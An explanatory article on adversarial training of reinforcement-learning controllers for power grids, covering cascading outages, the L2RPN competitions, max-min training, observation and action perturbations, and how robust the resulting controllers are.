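# Adversarial training for reinforcement-learning controllers in power grids: how it works, what it gains and where it stops

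## What does a reinforcement-learning controller do on a power grid, and what can disturb it?

A reinforcement-learning controller is a program that learns to operate equipment by trial and error, usually on a simulator. It observes the state of the system, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. On a power grid, it can switch lines, change the output of generators or keep voltages within limits. Adversarial training is meant to harden the controller by exposing it to disturbances before it operates real equipment. During training, a second algorithm, the adversary, cuts lines, falsifies measurements or interferes with commands. Which disturbances cause trouble depends on how electricity moves through the network.

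### How one lost line becomes a blackout

An operator cannot send power from a chosen power station to a chosen town. Power spreads over all the paths between generators and consumers, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance, the alternating-current equivalent of resistance. If two lines join the same two points and one has half the impedance of the other, it carries two thirds of the power. Each line also has a thermal limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains that current heats the metal and makes the line sag, and that a line that sags far enough can discharge to the ground. It gives this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Protective equipment therefore disconnects a line that stays overloaded, and its power moves to the other lines.

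Line loading is the current in a line divided by its thermal limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. Suppose three identical lines bring 180 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 80. Each line carries 60 megawatts, a loading of 0.75. If one line disconnects, the other two carry 90 megawatts each, a loading of about 1.13. If a second line then disconnects, the last one would have to carry more than twice its limit, and the city loses power.

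Operators guard against this with the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator. In the example, the criterion caps imports at 160 megawatts, although the three lines together could carry 240.

The criterion covers one loss, and a grid can suffer two. ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) gives a minute-by-minute account of such a case. At 11:51 a cable broke on a 400-kilovolt line carrying about 1,200 megawatts. The operator's software had calculated that this loss would load a certain 220-kilovolt line to 98.2 percent, just inside the limit. Then a stuck valve shut down a power station in the same area, some renewable generators dropped out, and the missing power had to come in over the connections that remained. The 220-kilovolt line reached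 142.9 percent. Eight and a half minutes after the first break the operator switched it off. The last two connections opened about three seconds later, and the isolated area collapsed in under a second, taking with it 28 percent of the Czech operator's load. The final findings, which ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) summarizes, describe the same chain. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission operators.)

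Voltage problems can also bring down a grid. An expert panel attributed the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 to a combination of factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, which led to fast voltage rises and a cascade of generators disconnecting (ENTSO-E, 2026). Three weeks later, excessive voltage tripped every transformer between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks in North Macedonia, according to a separate panel report (ENTSO-E, 2026).

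Checking the N-1 criterion means simulating the loss of each element in turn, and repeating this as demand and weather change. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe operators moving from a refresh every three hours toward one every 15 minutes, which leaves too little computing time to study every outage. Looking for remedies adds many more simulations. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) gives about 65,000 available switching actions for a test grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. Testing each action against each line loss takes 3.8 million simulations. A desktop computer simulates about 618 steps a second on that grid, according to *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (CodaLab, 2020), the rules page of a competition described below. The full check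 would therefore take about 1.7 hours, for a decision due in five minutes. Operators can shorten the list and add computers, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the grid. Grid2Op's *Introduction* counts 31,320 possible arrangements for a network of five substations and roughly 2 × 10²¹ for one of 36.

### The controller's task

Reinforcement learning has a short vocabulary for problems like this. The *state* is a snapshot of the grid, and the *observation* is the part of it, or the measurement of it, that reaches the controller. An *action* is one of the changes the controller can make. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. An *episode* is one run, from a starting state until time runs out or the grid fails. Training searches for the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards,

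E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Adversarial training adds a second player that tries to make the same sum small.

Two tasks recur in the research. The first is topology control with redispatch on a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances. The controller observes the loading of every line, the output of every generator, the consumption at every substation and how they are all currently connected. It can switch a line in or out, redispatch by raising one generator's output and lowering another's, or regroup the connections inside a substation. Lines, generators and consumers attach there to metal conductors called busbars, and dividing them between two busbars turns one junction into two, which changes the paths open to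 the power. The designer chooses the reward. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) rewards the squared margin between each line's current and its limit. Its controller does nothing until a line passes 95 percent of its limit, and such thresholds are common.

The second task is Volt-VAR control on a distribution grid, the lower-voltage network that ends at homes and businesses. Voltage falls along a feeder (a line serving many customers) as customers draw power, and rises where rooftop solar panels push power back. With voltage measured as a fraction of its nominal value, the drop along a section of line is roughly RP + XQ, where R and X are the section's resistance and reactance, P is the power that does useful work, and Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic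 fields. Customers largely determine P, but the controller can change Q by switching capacitors or adjusting the inverters that connect solar panels. It can also move the taps on voltage-regulating transformers. A typical reward subtracts points for each voltage outside the permitted band and for wasted energy.

A learned controller can act quickly because the heavy computation happens during training, and each decision then takes only one pass through a neural network. It could also reduce costs by making more use of cheap remedies for overloads. Kelly and colleagues rank switching lines and regrouping substations as the cheapest remedies, followed by redispatch and then disconnecting customers. They argue that operators underuse the cheapest ones because they cannot simulate all the options in time and so rely on experience. Conventional optimization also struggles with these options. Van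 der Sar and colleagues point out that including every topology choice makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

Many top competition entries have not relied on learning alone, though. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a 2020 competition in which all of the top ten teams on both tracks used a simulator to check candidate actions before choosing one. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second- and third-placed entries in the 2022 competition used no learning.

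### Grid2Op and L2RPN

Much of the evidence on line outages comes from one simulator, Grid2Op, an open-source package from the French transmission operator RTE. RTE launched the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions in 2019, and later editions run on Grid2Op. The first grid had 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. One used in 2020 had 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the design paper for a later round.

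Time advances in five-minute steps, and a standard one-week episode has 2,016 of them. A line above its limit disconnects after two or three steps (CodaLab's rules page gives both figures), and a line above 200 percent of its limit disconnects at once. The controller may change one substation and one line per step, and then cannot change them again for three steps. The game ends when any consumer loses supply or the grid splits into pieces, and the number of steps before that is the survival time. The steps are coarse enough that the whole Czech collapse would fit within two of them.

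The competition score is based on cost. Each step adds the price of energy lost as heat, plus redispatched energy at twice the market price. After a blackout, each remaining step adds the price of all unserved demand, multiplied by a penalty factor greater than one. The organizers rescale the total so that an immediate blackout scores −100 and a controller that never acts scores 0. Completing the scenarios scores 80, and also cutting energy losses by a fifth scores 100. The leaderboard score is the average over 24 separate weeks. Wasteful redispatch can therefore lower the score without any blackout, and a score of 50 does not mean that the controller survived half the weeks. The winner of the 2020 robustness track scored 59.26.

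That track introduced the adversary, which L2RPN calls the opponent. Once every 24 hours, at a random time, it disconnects one of ten lines for four hours. Omnes and colleagues made the probability of choosing line i proportional to ρᵢ/αᵢ, the line's current loading divided by its average loading. This favors lines that are unusually busy but still spreads the attacks across the ten lines. The opponent is a fixed adversary because its rule does not change while the controller learns. The designers considered training the opponent but decided against it because they lacked a reliable and diverse set of controllers to train it against. They also limited its attacks to lines already subject to scheduled maintenance outages, so that the competition would not be too hard.

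This is a weaker demand than the N-1 criterion, which covers every outage at every moment. A controller that gets through the week has survived only about seven particular outages. Still, without the opponent, the game would reward a controller for ignoring outages it does not foresee. Opponents also differ between studies. De Mol and colleagues choose the line to disconnect at random from two lines on their smaller grid and four on the larger, so two controllers "trained against an opponent" may have practiced on quite different outages.

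### Three places to interfere

An adversary can change the grid physically by cutting a line. It can also falsify the controller's observations (false data injection), alter the controller's actions before they reach the equipment, or change the equipment's settings. In a simple example, a feeder's voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal. The controller has one capacitor, which raises the voltage by 0.04 times nominal, and switches it on when the voltage reading is below 0.95.

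| Case | True voltage | Reading | Command | Voltage afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.93 | 0.93 | on | 0.97 |
| Physical change: a line upstream fails | 0.88 | 0.88 | on | 0.92 |
| Falsified observation | 0.93 | 0.99 | none | 0.93 |
| Altered action: the switch stays open | 0.93 | 0.93 | on | 0.93 |

All three disturbances leave customers with low voltage. When the line fails, the controller has correct readings, but even its best action can't restore the voltage. Only more equipment, or preparation before the failure, would have helped. When the reading is false, the controller doesn't take an available action that would correct the voltage. A policy that relies on this one meter can't detect the problem, because a healthy feeder would produce the same reading. The controller needs a second source of information or a more cautious policy, which will sometimes perform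 worse when nothing is wrong. If the switch stays open, the next reading reveals the failure, and a controller with another device could try that one.

A false observation makes the controller choose the action π(s + δ) instead of π(s), where π is its policy, s is the true state of the grid and δ is the error in the reading. An altered action replaces π(s) after the controller has chosen it. A physical change, such as a lost line, leaves both the reading and the chosen action intact but changes the action's effect on the grid. There is little reason to expect that training with lost lines will teach a controller to handle false readings.

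It also matters whether a disturbance is accidental or deliberate. Suppose a controller on a 59-line grid can handle the loss of any single line except one. If accidents hit all lines equally often, the controller will fail in one outage out of 59 on average, but an attacker who knows the weak line can make it fail every time. Average performance is therefore the natural measure for lightning and worn-out parts, and worst-case performance is the natural measure for deliberate attacks. The L2RPN opponent falls between the two because it targets busy lines more often but has no information about the controller.

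White-box and black-box attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the controller's internal parameters and can calculate which small change to the readings will do the most harm. A black-box attack works without them, for instance by watching how outputs respond to inputs. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe extraction attacks that infer a model's parameters from repeated queries, which can bring a black-box attacker closer to white-box knowledge. They also stress that grids constrain an attacker in ways that image recognition does not, because false readings have to agree with the laws of physics and get past operators' existing detectors.

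A controller is robust if its performance holds during a disturbance, and resilient if its performance drops and then recovers. On the feeder, robustness means that the voltage stays within the band, and resilience means that it leaves the band and soon comes back. Robustness failed on the Czech grid at 11:59, and by 17:35 the distribution companies had restored all the lost load. L2RPN scores barely measure resilience. A controller gets credit for bringing an overloaded line back under its limit before the line disconnects, but a blackout ends the episode. CodaLab's rules leave out restoration for simplicity, although real grids do restart.

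## How does adversarial training work?

Ordinary training maximizes the expected sum of rewards on an undisturbed grid. Adversarial training searches for the policy that does best under the worst disturbance allowed:

max over π, min over ν, of J(π, ν).

Here π is the controller's policy, ν is the adversary's, and J(π, ν) is that sum when the controller follows π and the adversary follows ν. The adversary's reward is the controller's with the sign reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game. The designer fixes the set of disturbances the adversary can use, such as cutting one line a day or adding an error of at most 0.1 to each voltage reading. Training prepares the controller only for disturbances in that set.

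### Two postures and two lines

Suppose a controller must choose one of two arrangements of a grid's lines and generators before an adversary cuts line 1 or line 2.

| Posture | Score if line 1 is cut | Score if line 2 is cut | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

A is better if cuts hit both lines equally often, but B is better if the controller has to choose one posture and be ready for the worst case. This is because B does 5 points worse than A on average but 30 points better in the worst case.

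A poorly chosen adversary can lead training to the wrong choice. If the adversary always cuts line 2, A scores 100 and B scores 50, so training settles on A. The controller then does very well in training but badly when line 1 fails.

The controller can improve on always playing B by choosing randomly between A and B. If it plays A with probability p, its expected result is 60 − 40p when the adversary cuts line 1 and 50 + 50p when the adversary cuts line 2. The lower of these two numbers is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/9, which guarantees an expected result of about 55.6. The adversary can keep any controller to that same expected result at most by cutting line 1 with probability 5/9 and line 2 otherwise. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

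The random choice helps only if the adversary cannot see which posture was chosen. On a simulated grid, the adversary often observes the posture before it cuts a line. It would then cut line 1 under A and line 2 under B, and the mixture would score about 46.7, worse than always playing B.

Training on random disturbances, often called domain randomization, replaces the minimum in the objective with an average. The designer picks a probability distribution over disturbances, and the controller maximizes its expected score. This suits accidents, provided the distribution is roughly right, and it requires no second learner. But harmful cases may be rare in training. On the 59-line grid with one weak line, training that cuts one random line a day hits that line in only about 11 percent of week-long episodes. If the harmful case is one particular pair of lines, a random pair matches it on average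 once in 1,711 draws. A learned adversary that has found the weak spot can attack it in every episode. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar reason for using an adversary, which is that training on random disturbances often takes large amounts of data to make a controller robust.

### Training against a fixed adversary

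The simplest procedure trains the adversary first and then freezes it. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, did this for a controller that had won an L2RPN competition. They first treated the finished controller as part of the environment. A second network observed the grid, chose a line to cut and received the negative of the controller's reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning taught it which cuts did the most harm. They then froze this adversary and resumed training the controller, with the objective

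max over θ of J(θ, θ′),

where θ stands for the controller's parameters and θ′ for the adversary's, which no longer change. At each step the adversary observes the grid and may cut a line. The simulator computes the new power flows, the controller responds, and the program stores the observation, the action and the reward. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts θ to make actions that led to good outcomes more likely.

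This objective no longer includes the minimum over adversaries, so it offers no protection against a different adversary. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues warned in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a controller could overfit to a fixed adversary, as posture A does in the example. Pan and colleagues accepted this risk because experiments in other fields suggested that training both sides in turn converges slowly and adds no robustness. They left the full max-min problem to future work.

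### Updating the controller and the adversary in turn

Pinto and colleagues keep retraining the adversary. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, starts both networks with random parameters and repeats two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes and update the controller to raise its reward.
2. Hold the controller fixed, run new episodes and update the adversary to lower that reward.

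The researchers tested the method on simulated machines, including a two-legged walker whose adversary pushes on its feet. A push can represent an error in the simulator because extra friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. Across 50 training runs per task, the method produced higher average rewards than ordinary training on four tasks, even with no adversary acting. The controllers also coped better when the researchers changed a machine's mass or the friction of the floor. The best single controllers differed less. The method's best scored 5,854 on the walker, against 5,418 for ordinary training, and 354 on a swimming robot, against 358.

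Alternating updates may not converge. If the adversary cuts line 2, the controller learns posture A. The adversary then switches to line 1, the controller moves to posture B, the adversary returns to line 2, and the cycle repeats. If training stops at the wrong moment, the final controller uses A. Neural networks change in smaller steps and often choose actions at random, which may weaken the cycle but does not rule it out.

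A controller can also learn too little if the adversary wins too easily. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the states of a simulated walker during this kind of training and found that it spent much of the time slumped or barely moving, where it learned little about walking. A grid controller would have the same problem if every attack caused an immediate blackout. The paper's remedy is to give the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where r is the controller's reward and R(s) grows as the machine nears failure. The adversary therefore gets less reward for attacking a controller that is already close to failure.

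To test the result, Wu and colleagues froze each finished controller and trained an adversary further against it. Their method, which also changes how the networks estimate value, scored 300 on the walking task, compared with 258 for the 2017 method. The standard deviation was about 50 over five training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. On a pole-balancing task, both methods scored about 498.

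### Falsifying readings within a bounded set

False readings need a different model, because the controller no longer sees the state of the grid. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call theirs the state-adversarial decision process. For every true state s, the designer defines a set B(s) of readings that the adversary may show. The usual choice lets each reading differ from the truth by at most ε. The adversary picks a false reading ŝ from B(s), the controller acts on ŝ, and the grid responds from s. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state satisfies

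V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The false reading enters only through the policy, while the true state determines what happens next.

For a small problem, a computer can store V as a table and apply this equation repeatedly until the values converge to the exact worst case. Finding the best policy is harder. The same 2020 paper gives a counterexample in which a randomized policy beats every deterministic one. In that example no policy is best in all states at once, because protecting one state lowers the value of another. (The result covers policies without memory.)

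Memory can help the controller. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that an adversary facing a fixed controller has an ordinary learning problem because it sees the true state. The controller does not, so even against a fixed adversary its best action can depend on earlier readings. With memory, it might detect, for example, that a voltage reading jumped from 0.93 to 0.99 although no device had moved.

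Training a network to choose false readings takes many episodes. A white-box attacker can find a harmful reading more cheaply by following a gradient. Let L(s) be a loss that rises as the controller's decision at reading s gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the largest allowed size:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size η and moves the result back to the nearest allowed value if it leaves the permitted range:

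s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip( s⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(s⁽ᵏ⁾)), s − ε, s + ε ).

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, use ε = 0.1 and η = 0.0125 for voltage readings. Suppose the true reading is 0.93 and the controller decides worst when it sees 0.98, so that L(v) = −(v − 0.98)². The slope at 0.93 is +0.10. FGSM uses only the sign and jumps to 1.03, well past the peak. The loss there is −0.0025, the same as at the start, so the attack has gained nothing. PGD finds the peak in four steps:

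| Step | Current reading | Slope of L | Next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9300 | +0.100 | 0.9425 |
| 2 | 0.9425 | +0.075 | 0.9550 |
| 3 | 0.9550 | +0.050 | 0.9675 |
| 4 | 0.9675 | +0.025 | 0.9800 |
| 5 | 0.9800 | 0 | 0.9800 |

If the loss kept rising, PGD would move the reading to 1.03 in eight steps, and clipping would keep it there. Chung and Zhang allow 20 steps from a random starting point, enough to cross the whole permitted range. In their tests, 92 percent of FGSM's false readings were at the limit, compared with 44 percent of PGD's, although PGD lowered the controller's estimated values about twice as much. With many meters, both methods shift all the readings at once, moving each reading in its own direction. Neither formula requires the shifted readings to be physically consistent.

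### How false readings enter the learning updates

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected sum of future rewards after action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate toward a target, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Chung and Zhang compute the target from a PGD-perturbed version of the next state, ŝ′:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(ŝ′, a′).

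Suppose the reward is −1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the best next value is −4 at the true reading and −6 at the false one. Using the false reading lowers the target from −4.6 to −6.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of −4.6 moves to −4.78. Over many such updates, the controller learns to avoid actions that lead to states where a false reading greatly lowers the estimated value.

Chung and Zhang's target uses the false reading as if it were the true state. In the state-adversarial equation, the false reading determines the action and the true state determines the result. The matching target would be r + γQ(s′, a*), where a* is the action that looks best at ŝ′. The two targets can differ sharply when the false reading looks healthier than the true state. If a true voltage of 0.93 appears as 0.98, their target may rise even though customers still have low voltage.

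Adding attacked states to the stored experience that Q-learning samples is an old idea. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a 2017 version that perturbs states to maximize the error in the value estimate. This approach has done poorly in some tests outside power grids. In 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a controller for the video game Pong that was trained with half of its frames under attack did no better under a ten-step PGD attack than a controller with no defense. Both scored −21, the lowest possible score.

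Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They average the following expression over many episodes and change the parameters θ in the direction it gives:

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | ŝₜ) · Aₜ,

where Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Take the one-capacitor feeder again, with a true voltage of 0.93 and a false reading of 0.99, and suppose the policy switches the capacitor on at that reading with probability 0.10. On one occasion it does so, the voltage recovers, and the outcome is 2 points better than expected. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of switching on, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability to about 0.117. With enough repetitions, the controller learns to switch the capacitor on at 0.99. That has a cost when the reading is true. A true 0.99 rises to 1.03, which is still acceptable, but if the habit spreads to readings of 1.02, the voltage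 will reach 1.06 and break the limit.

The update has to use the reading the controller acted on. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that using the true state instead worsened performance. When the adversary cuts lines rather than altering readings, the same formula applies with the true readings.

### Disturbing the controller's actions

Action-robust training prepares a controller for equipment that does not follow its commands exactly. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary that adds an error δ of at most ε to each action, and trains the policy to maximize its return under the worst such errors. For instance, if a line needs at least 20 megawatts of relief and generators may deliver 5 megawatts less than commanded, the robust command is 25 megawatts.

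In one of two earlier variants, the adversary's action has a fixed probability of replacing the controller's. In the other, the environment receives a weighted average of both actions. Replacement suits switches, which are either open or closed, while averaging and small errors suit generators and inverters with adjustable output.

Nie and colleagues avoid training a separate adversary. They learn a second value estimate that assumes the worst error at every later step:

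Q_adv(s, a) ← r + γ · E[ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ].

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the minimum. The policy then maximizes a weighted mix of the ordinary and worst-case estimates, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on the ordinary one. On a simulated running robot, the method scored 12,088 without attacks and 3,228 under the strongest attack. Ordinary training scored 9,745 and 2,941, and training with random noise scored 11,167 and 2,902. The older variants scored only 1,461 and 676. Noise helped much more on a four-legged robot, where it raised the score under the strongest attack from 719 to 2,130, while the new method scored 2,853. Random noise can therefore provide much of the benefit on some tasks and none on others. The strongest attack uses the same worst-case equation as the new method's training, which may favor that method.

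### Penalizing sensitive policies

Policy regularization needs no attacked episodes. It adds a penalty for giving different answers to similar readings, so that training minimizes

ordinary loss + λ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The justification is a theorem from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. It limits the value lost to the worst false readings to a constant times the largest change that those readings can cause in the action probabilities.

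*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant to 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. For γ = 0.99, this changes the constant by about 1 percent. The bound is very loose in either form. With the same γ and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 20,000, yet no policy can lose more than 100. The theorem motivates the penalty, but it does not certify a typical controller because it is informative only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than half a percentage point.

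The penalty has nevertheless worked well in experiments. In the 2020 paper, a controller trained with it on a simulated humanoid scored 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 884 for an undefended controller. Adversarial training with attacks on half the steps scored 98 under attack and only 234 without one, so the simple form of adversarial training was worse here than no defense. Even the weak attacks used in that training destabilized learning.

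In 2021 Zhang and colleagues combined the penalty with alternating training and memory. They trained 21 controllers of each kind, attacked each controller with hundreds of adversaries, and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell below gives that controller's score without attacks, then its score under the most damaging attack.

| Training | Four-legged robot | Running robot |
|---|---|---|
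| Ordinary | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Penalty only | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Alternating only | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Alternating with memory | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Alternating with memory and penalty | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The penalty alone nearly halved the running robot's performance without attacks. Alternating training alone left the four-legged robot barely able to function under attack, perhaps because its 111 readings gave the adversary so many values to alter. Combining the two gave the best worst-case performance on both robots and only modestly reduced performance without attacks. Andam and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern, in which adding the penalty to other defenses makes them more robust. They also adjust λ automatically during training, raising it when an estimate of worst-case performance falls below a chosen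 minimum and lowering it otherwise.

The penalty may suit grid control less well, because small differences between readings can call for different actions. With an error bound of 0.1, the penalty pushes a controller to treat voltages of 0.93 and 1.03 alike, although only 0.93 needs correction.

### Choosing the starting point and the strength of attacks

Training often begins with a competent controller because an untrained one fails even without attacks, and its failures are little help in learning how to respond to them. Pan and colleagues found it difficult to train from random parameters, so they gave their controller 100 rounds of clean training followed by 100 with the adversary. Chung and Zhang left the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes free of attacks, then applied attacks with probability 0.5, because strong perturbations early in training had caused instability. Another option is to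 compute the attacks on a frozen, pretrained controller. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) does this with FGSM or PGD, uses the attacks to perturb part of each training batch, and adds the sensitivity penalty.

Attacks have to be far enough apart to allow recovery. Pan and colleagues allowed one every 50 steps, about four hours of grid time, which is nearly six times as often as the L2RPN opponent. They allowed attacks on about a sixth of the lines and excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. An instant blackout gives the controller no chance to practice a response, but an operator would especially want it to prepare for the loss of those lines.

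The size of the perturbation should reflect what could plausibly go wrong, such as a meter's error. In practice, researchers also tune it for performance. Nie and colleagues tested controllers against action errors of 0.2 and got the best results from training with errors between 0.20 and 0.25. Chung and Zhang allow perturbations of up to 0.1, which is large for a voltage reading because it equals the full width of the permitted band.

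A single fixed attack size may be wrong for most states. In an example from *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in open country can recover from a large disturbance that would make its task impossible on a narrow bridge. A grid with one remaining import line resembles the bridge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues therefore limit each attack so that a fraction α of the gap between the undisturbed and worst-case values remains achievable. If a state is worth 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst one, α = 0.3 means that an attack must leave at least 44 within reach. They report that training with intermediate values of α gives better robustness across a range of attack sizes than training with a fixed or randomly drawn size, with little loss of performance without attacks.

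### What an exact solution would guarantee

If training found the exact max-min policy, its expected score against the worst permitted adversary would be a guaranteed minimum, and no other policy would have a higher one. Some small problems can be solved exactly. Wu and colleagues note that the zero-sum game has an equilibrium when the numbers of states and actions are finite and both players see the true state. Schott and colleagues point to robust value iteration, a table-based algorithm that converges to the best policy against worst-case changes in how the environment behaves.

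Even an exact guarantee would apply only to the average score in a simulator. A high average can still include episodes that end in blackouts, and v may be unacceptably low.

The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks because training only approximates both the maximum and the minimum. The score is a function of both sets of parameters with many peaks, and following gradients can lead to a poor solution or to endless cycling. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) says the exact solution may be prohibitively difficult to find and gives this as the reason for alternating updates. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), alternation is flawed because the adversary learns from episodes of a controller that then keeps changing. Nie and colleagues prove that their procedure converges, but the proof assumes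 exact updates, which their neural networks only approximate.

An imperfect adversary also makes a controller look safer than it is. The controller's score against any particular adversary is at or above its true worst case, whereas a guarantee requires a number at or below it. If the adversary has found only line 2, posture A scores 100, although its true worst case is 20. The gap can be large in practice. In 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary controller for the four-legged robot scored 268 under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under their learned adversary.

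Mathematical bounds on a neural network's output can sometimes prove that no reading in B(s) would change the controller's action. Each proof covers one decision in one state, and the controller makes 2,016 decisions in a simulated week.

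## Does training against line outages keep a grid running?

Training with line outages usually helps a controller keep the grid running longer when lines fail, with measured gains of about seven hours to about a day of grid time. In the harder tests, though, the grid still blacks out long before the end of the run. The studies also differ in how well they separate the effect of training from other differences between controllers.

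### The competitions of 2020

RTE ran two L2RPN competitions in 2020 on a grid of 36 substations. The first, WCCI, had no opponent. The robustness track of the second, NeurIPS, added an opponent that disconnects one of ten lines for four hours once a day. Omnes and colleagues, who designed it, wanted its attacks to be dangerous but also spread fairly evenly across the ten lines, so that the teams could not predict them. These aims conflict, because the most dangerous attack would often hit the same few lines. The opponent's weighted random choice of line is a compromise, and a controller can do well against it without being ready for the worst attack at every moment.

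The designers then ran four of the leading entries and two simple baselines through both competitions. One baseline never acts, and the other only reconnects lines.

| Controller | Entered in | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | NeurIPS | 71 | 61 |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 64 | 52 |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 74 | 45 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58 | 19 |
| Reconnect lines only | baseline | 26 | 11 |
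| Do nothing | baseline | 0 | 0 |

The three NeurIPS entries scored 10, 12 and 29 points lower with the opponent than without it, while the WCCI entry scored 39 points lower, losing two thirds of its score. The NeurIPS entries also outscored the WCCI entry when there was no opponent, so preparing for outages did not obviously hurt them in calm conditions. Omnes and colleagues took this as a sign that training with the opponent works, but they had only one strong WCCI entry and wrote that they could not draw a full conclusion from it.

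More WCCI entries would not have settled the matter, because the teams built their controllers differently. Van der Sar and colleagues report that WCCI allowed only changes to the grid's topology, while NeurIPS also allowed redispatch. NeurIPS teams could develop remedies that WCCI teams had no reason to build. The top three NeurIPS entries also used three different learning algorithms. The winner evolved its policy by random variation and selection, and simulated its most promising actions before choosing one. The runner-up imitated a program that searched through 208 actions, then learned by trial and error. The third-placed team combined two Q-learning controllers with different strategies. Two of the three also returned the grid to its standard layout whenever it was safe. Any of these choices could affect how a controller copes with a lost line. Isolating the effect of training would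 require training the same controller twice, once with outages and once without.

### Measuring readiness for the next outage

A controller can lose competition points by being unprepared for an outage or by responding badly to it. To measure preparation alone, Omnes and colleagues simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines at every step of a run without an opponent. They gave a line a stability score S of 1 if its loss caused no overload, and 0 if it did.

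There are two obvious ways to combine the ten scores, and both have drawbacks. The average rates a grid with one dangerous line as 90 percent secure, although an attacker needs only that line. The minimum rates it as 0, the same as a grid on which all ten lines are dangerous. The researchers' metric falls between them. It sorts the lines from least to most secure and computes

R = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ, with wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/(n − 1)),

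where S₁ is the lowest stability score and n is the number of lines. They set λ so that the worst 20 percent of lines carry 95 percent of the weight.

With ten lines, the worst 20 percent are two lines. Each weight is a fixed fraction q of the one before it, so the two worst lines carry (1 − q²)/(1 − q¹⁰) of the total weight. This equals 0.95 when q is about 0.224. The worst line then carries about 78 percent of the weight, the next one 17 percent, and the other eight share the remaining 5 percent. One insecure line therefore lowers the score by 78 percent of the maximum, two by 95 percent, and three by about 99 percent. This makes the metric close to a worst-case test, and its average over a week mostly reflects how much of the time the grid could have lost any one of the ten lines without an overload.

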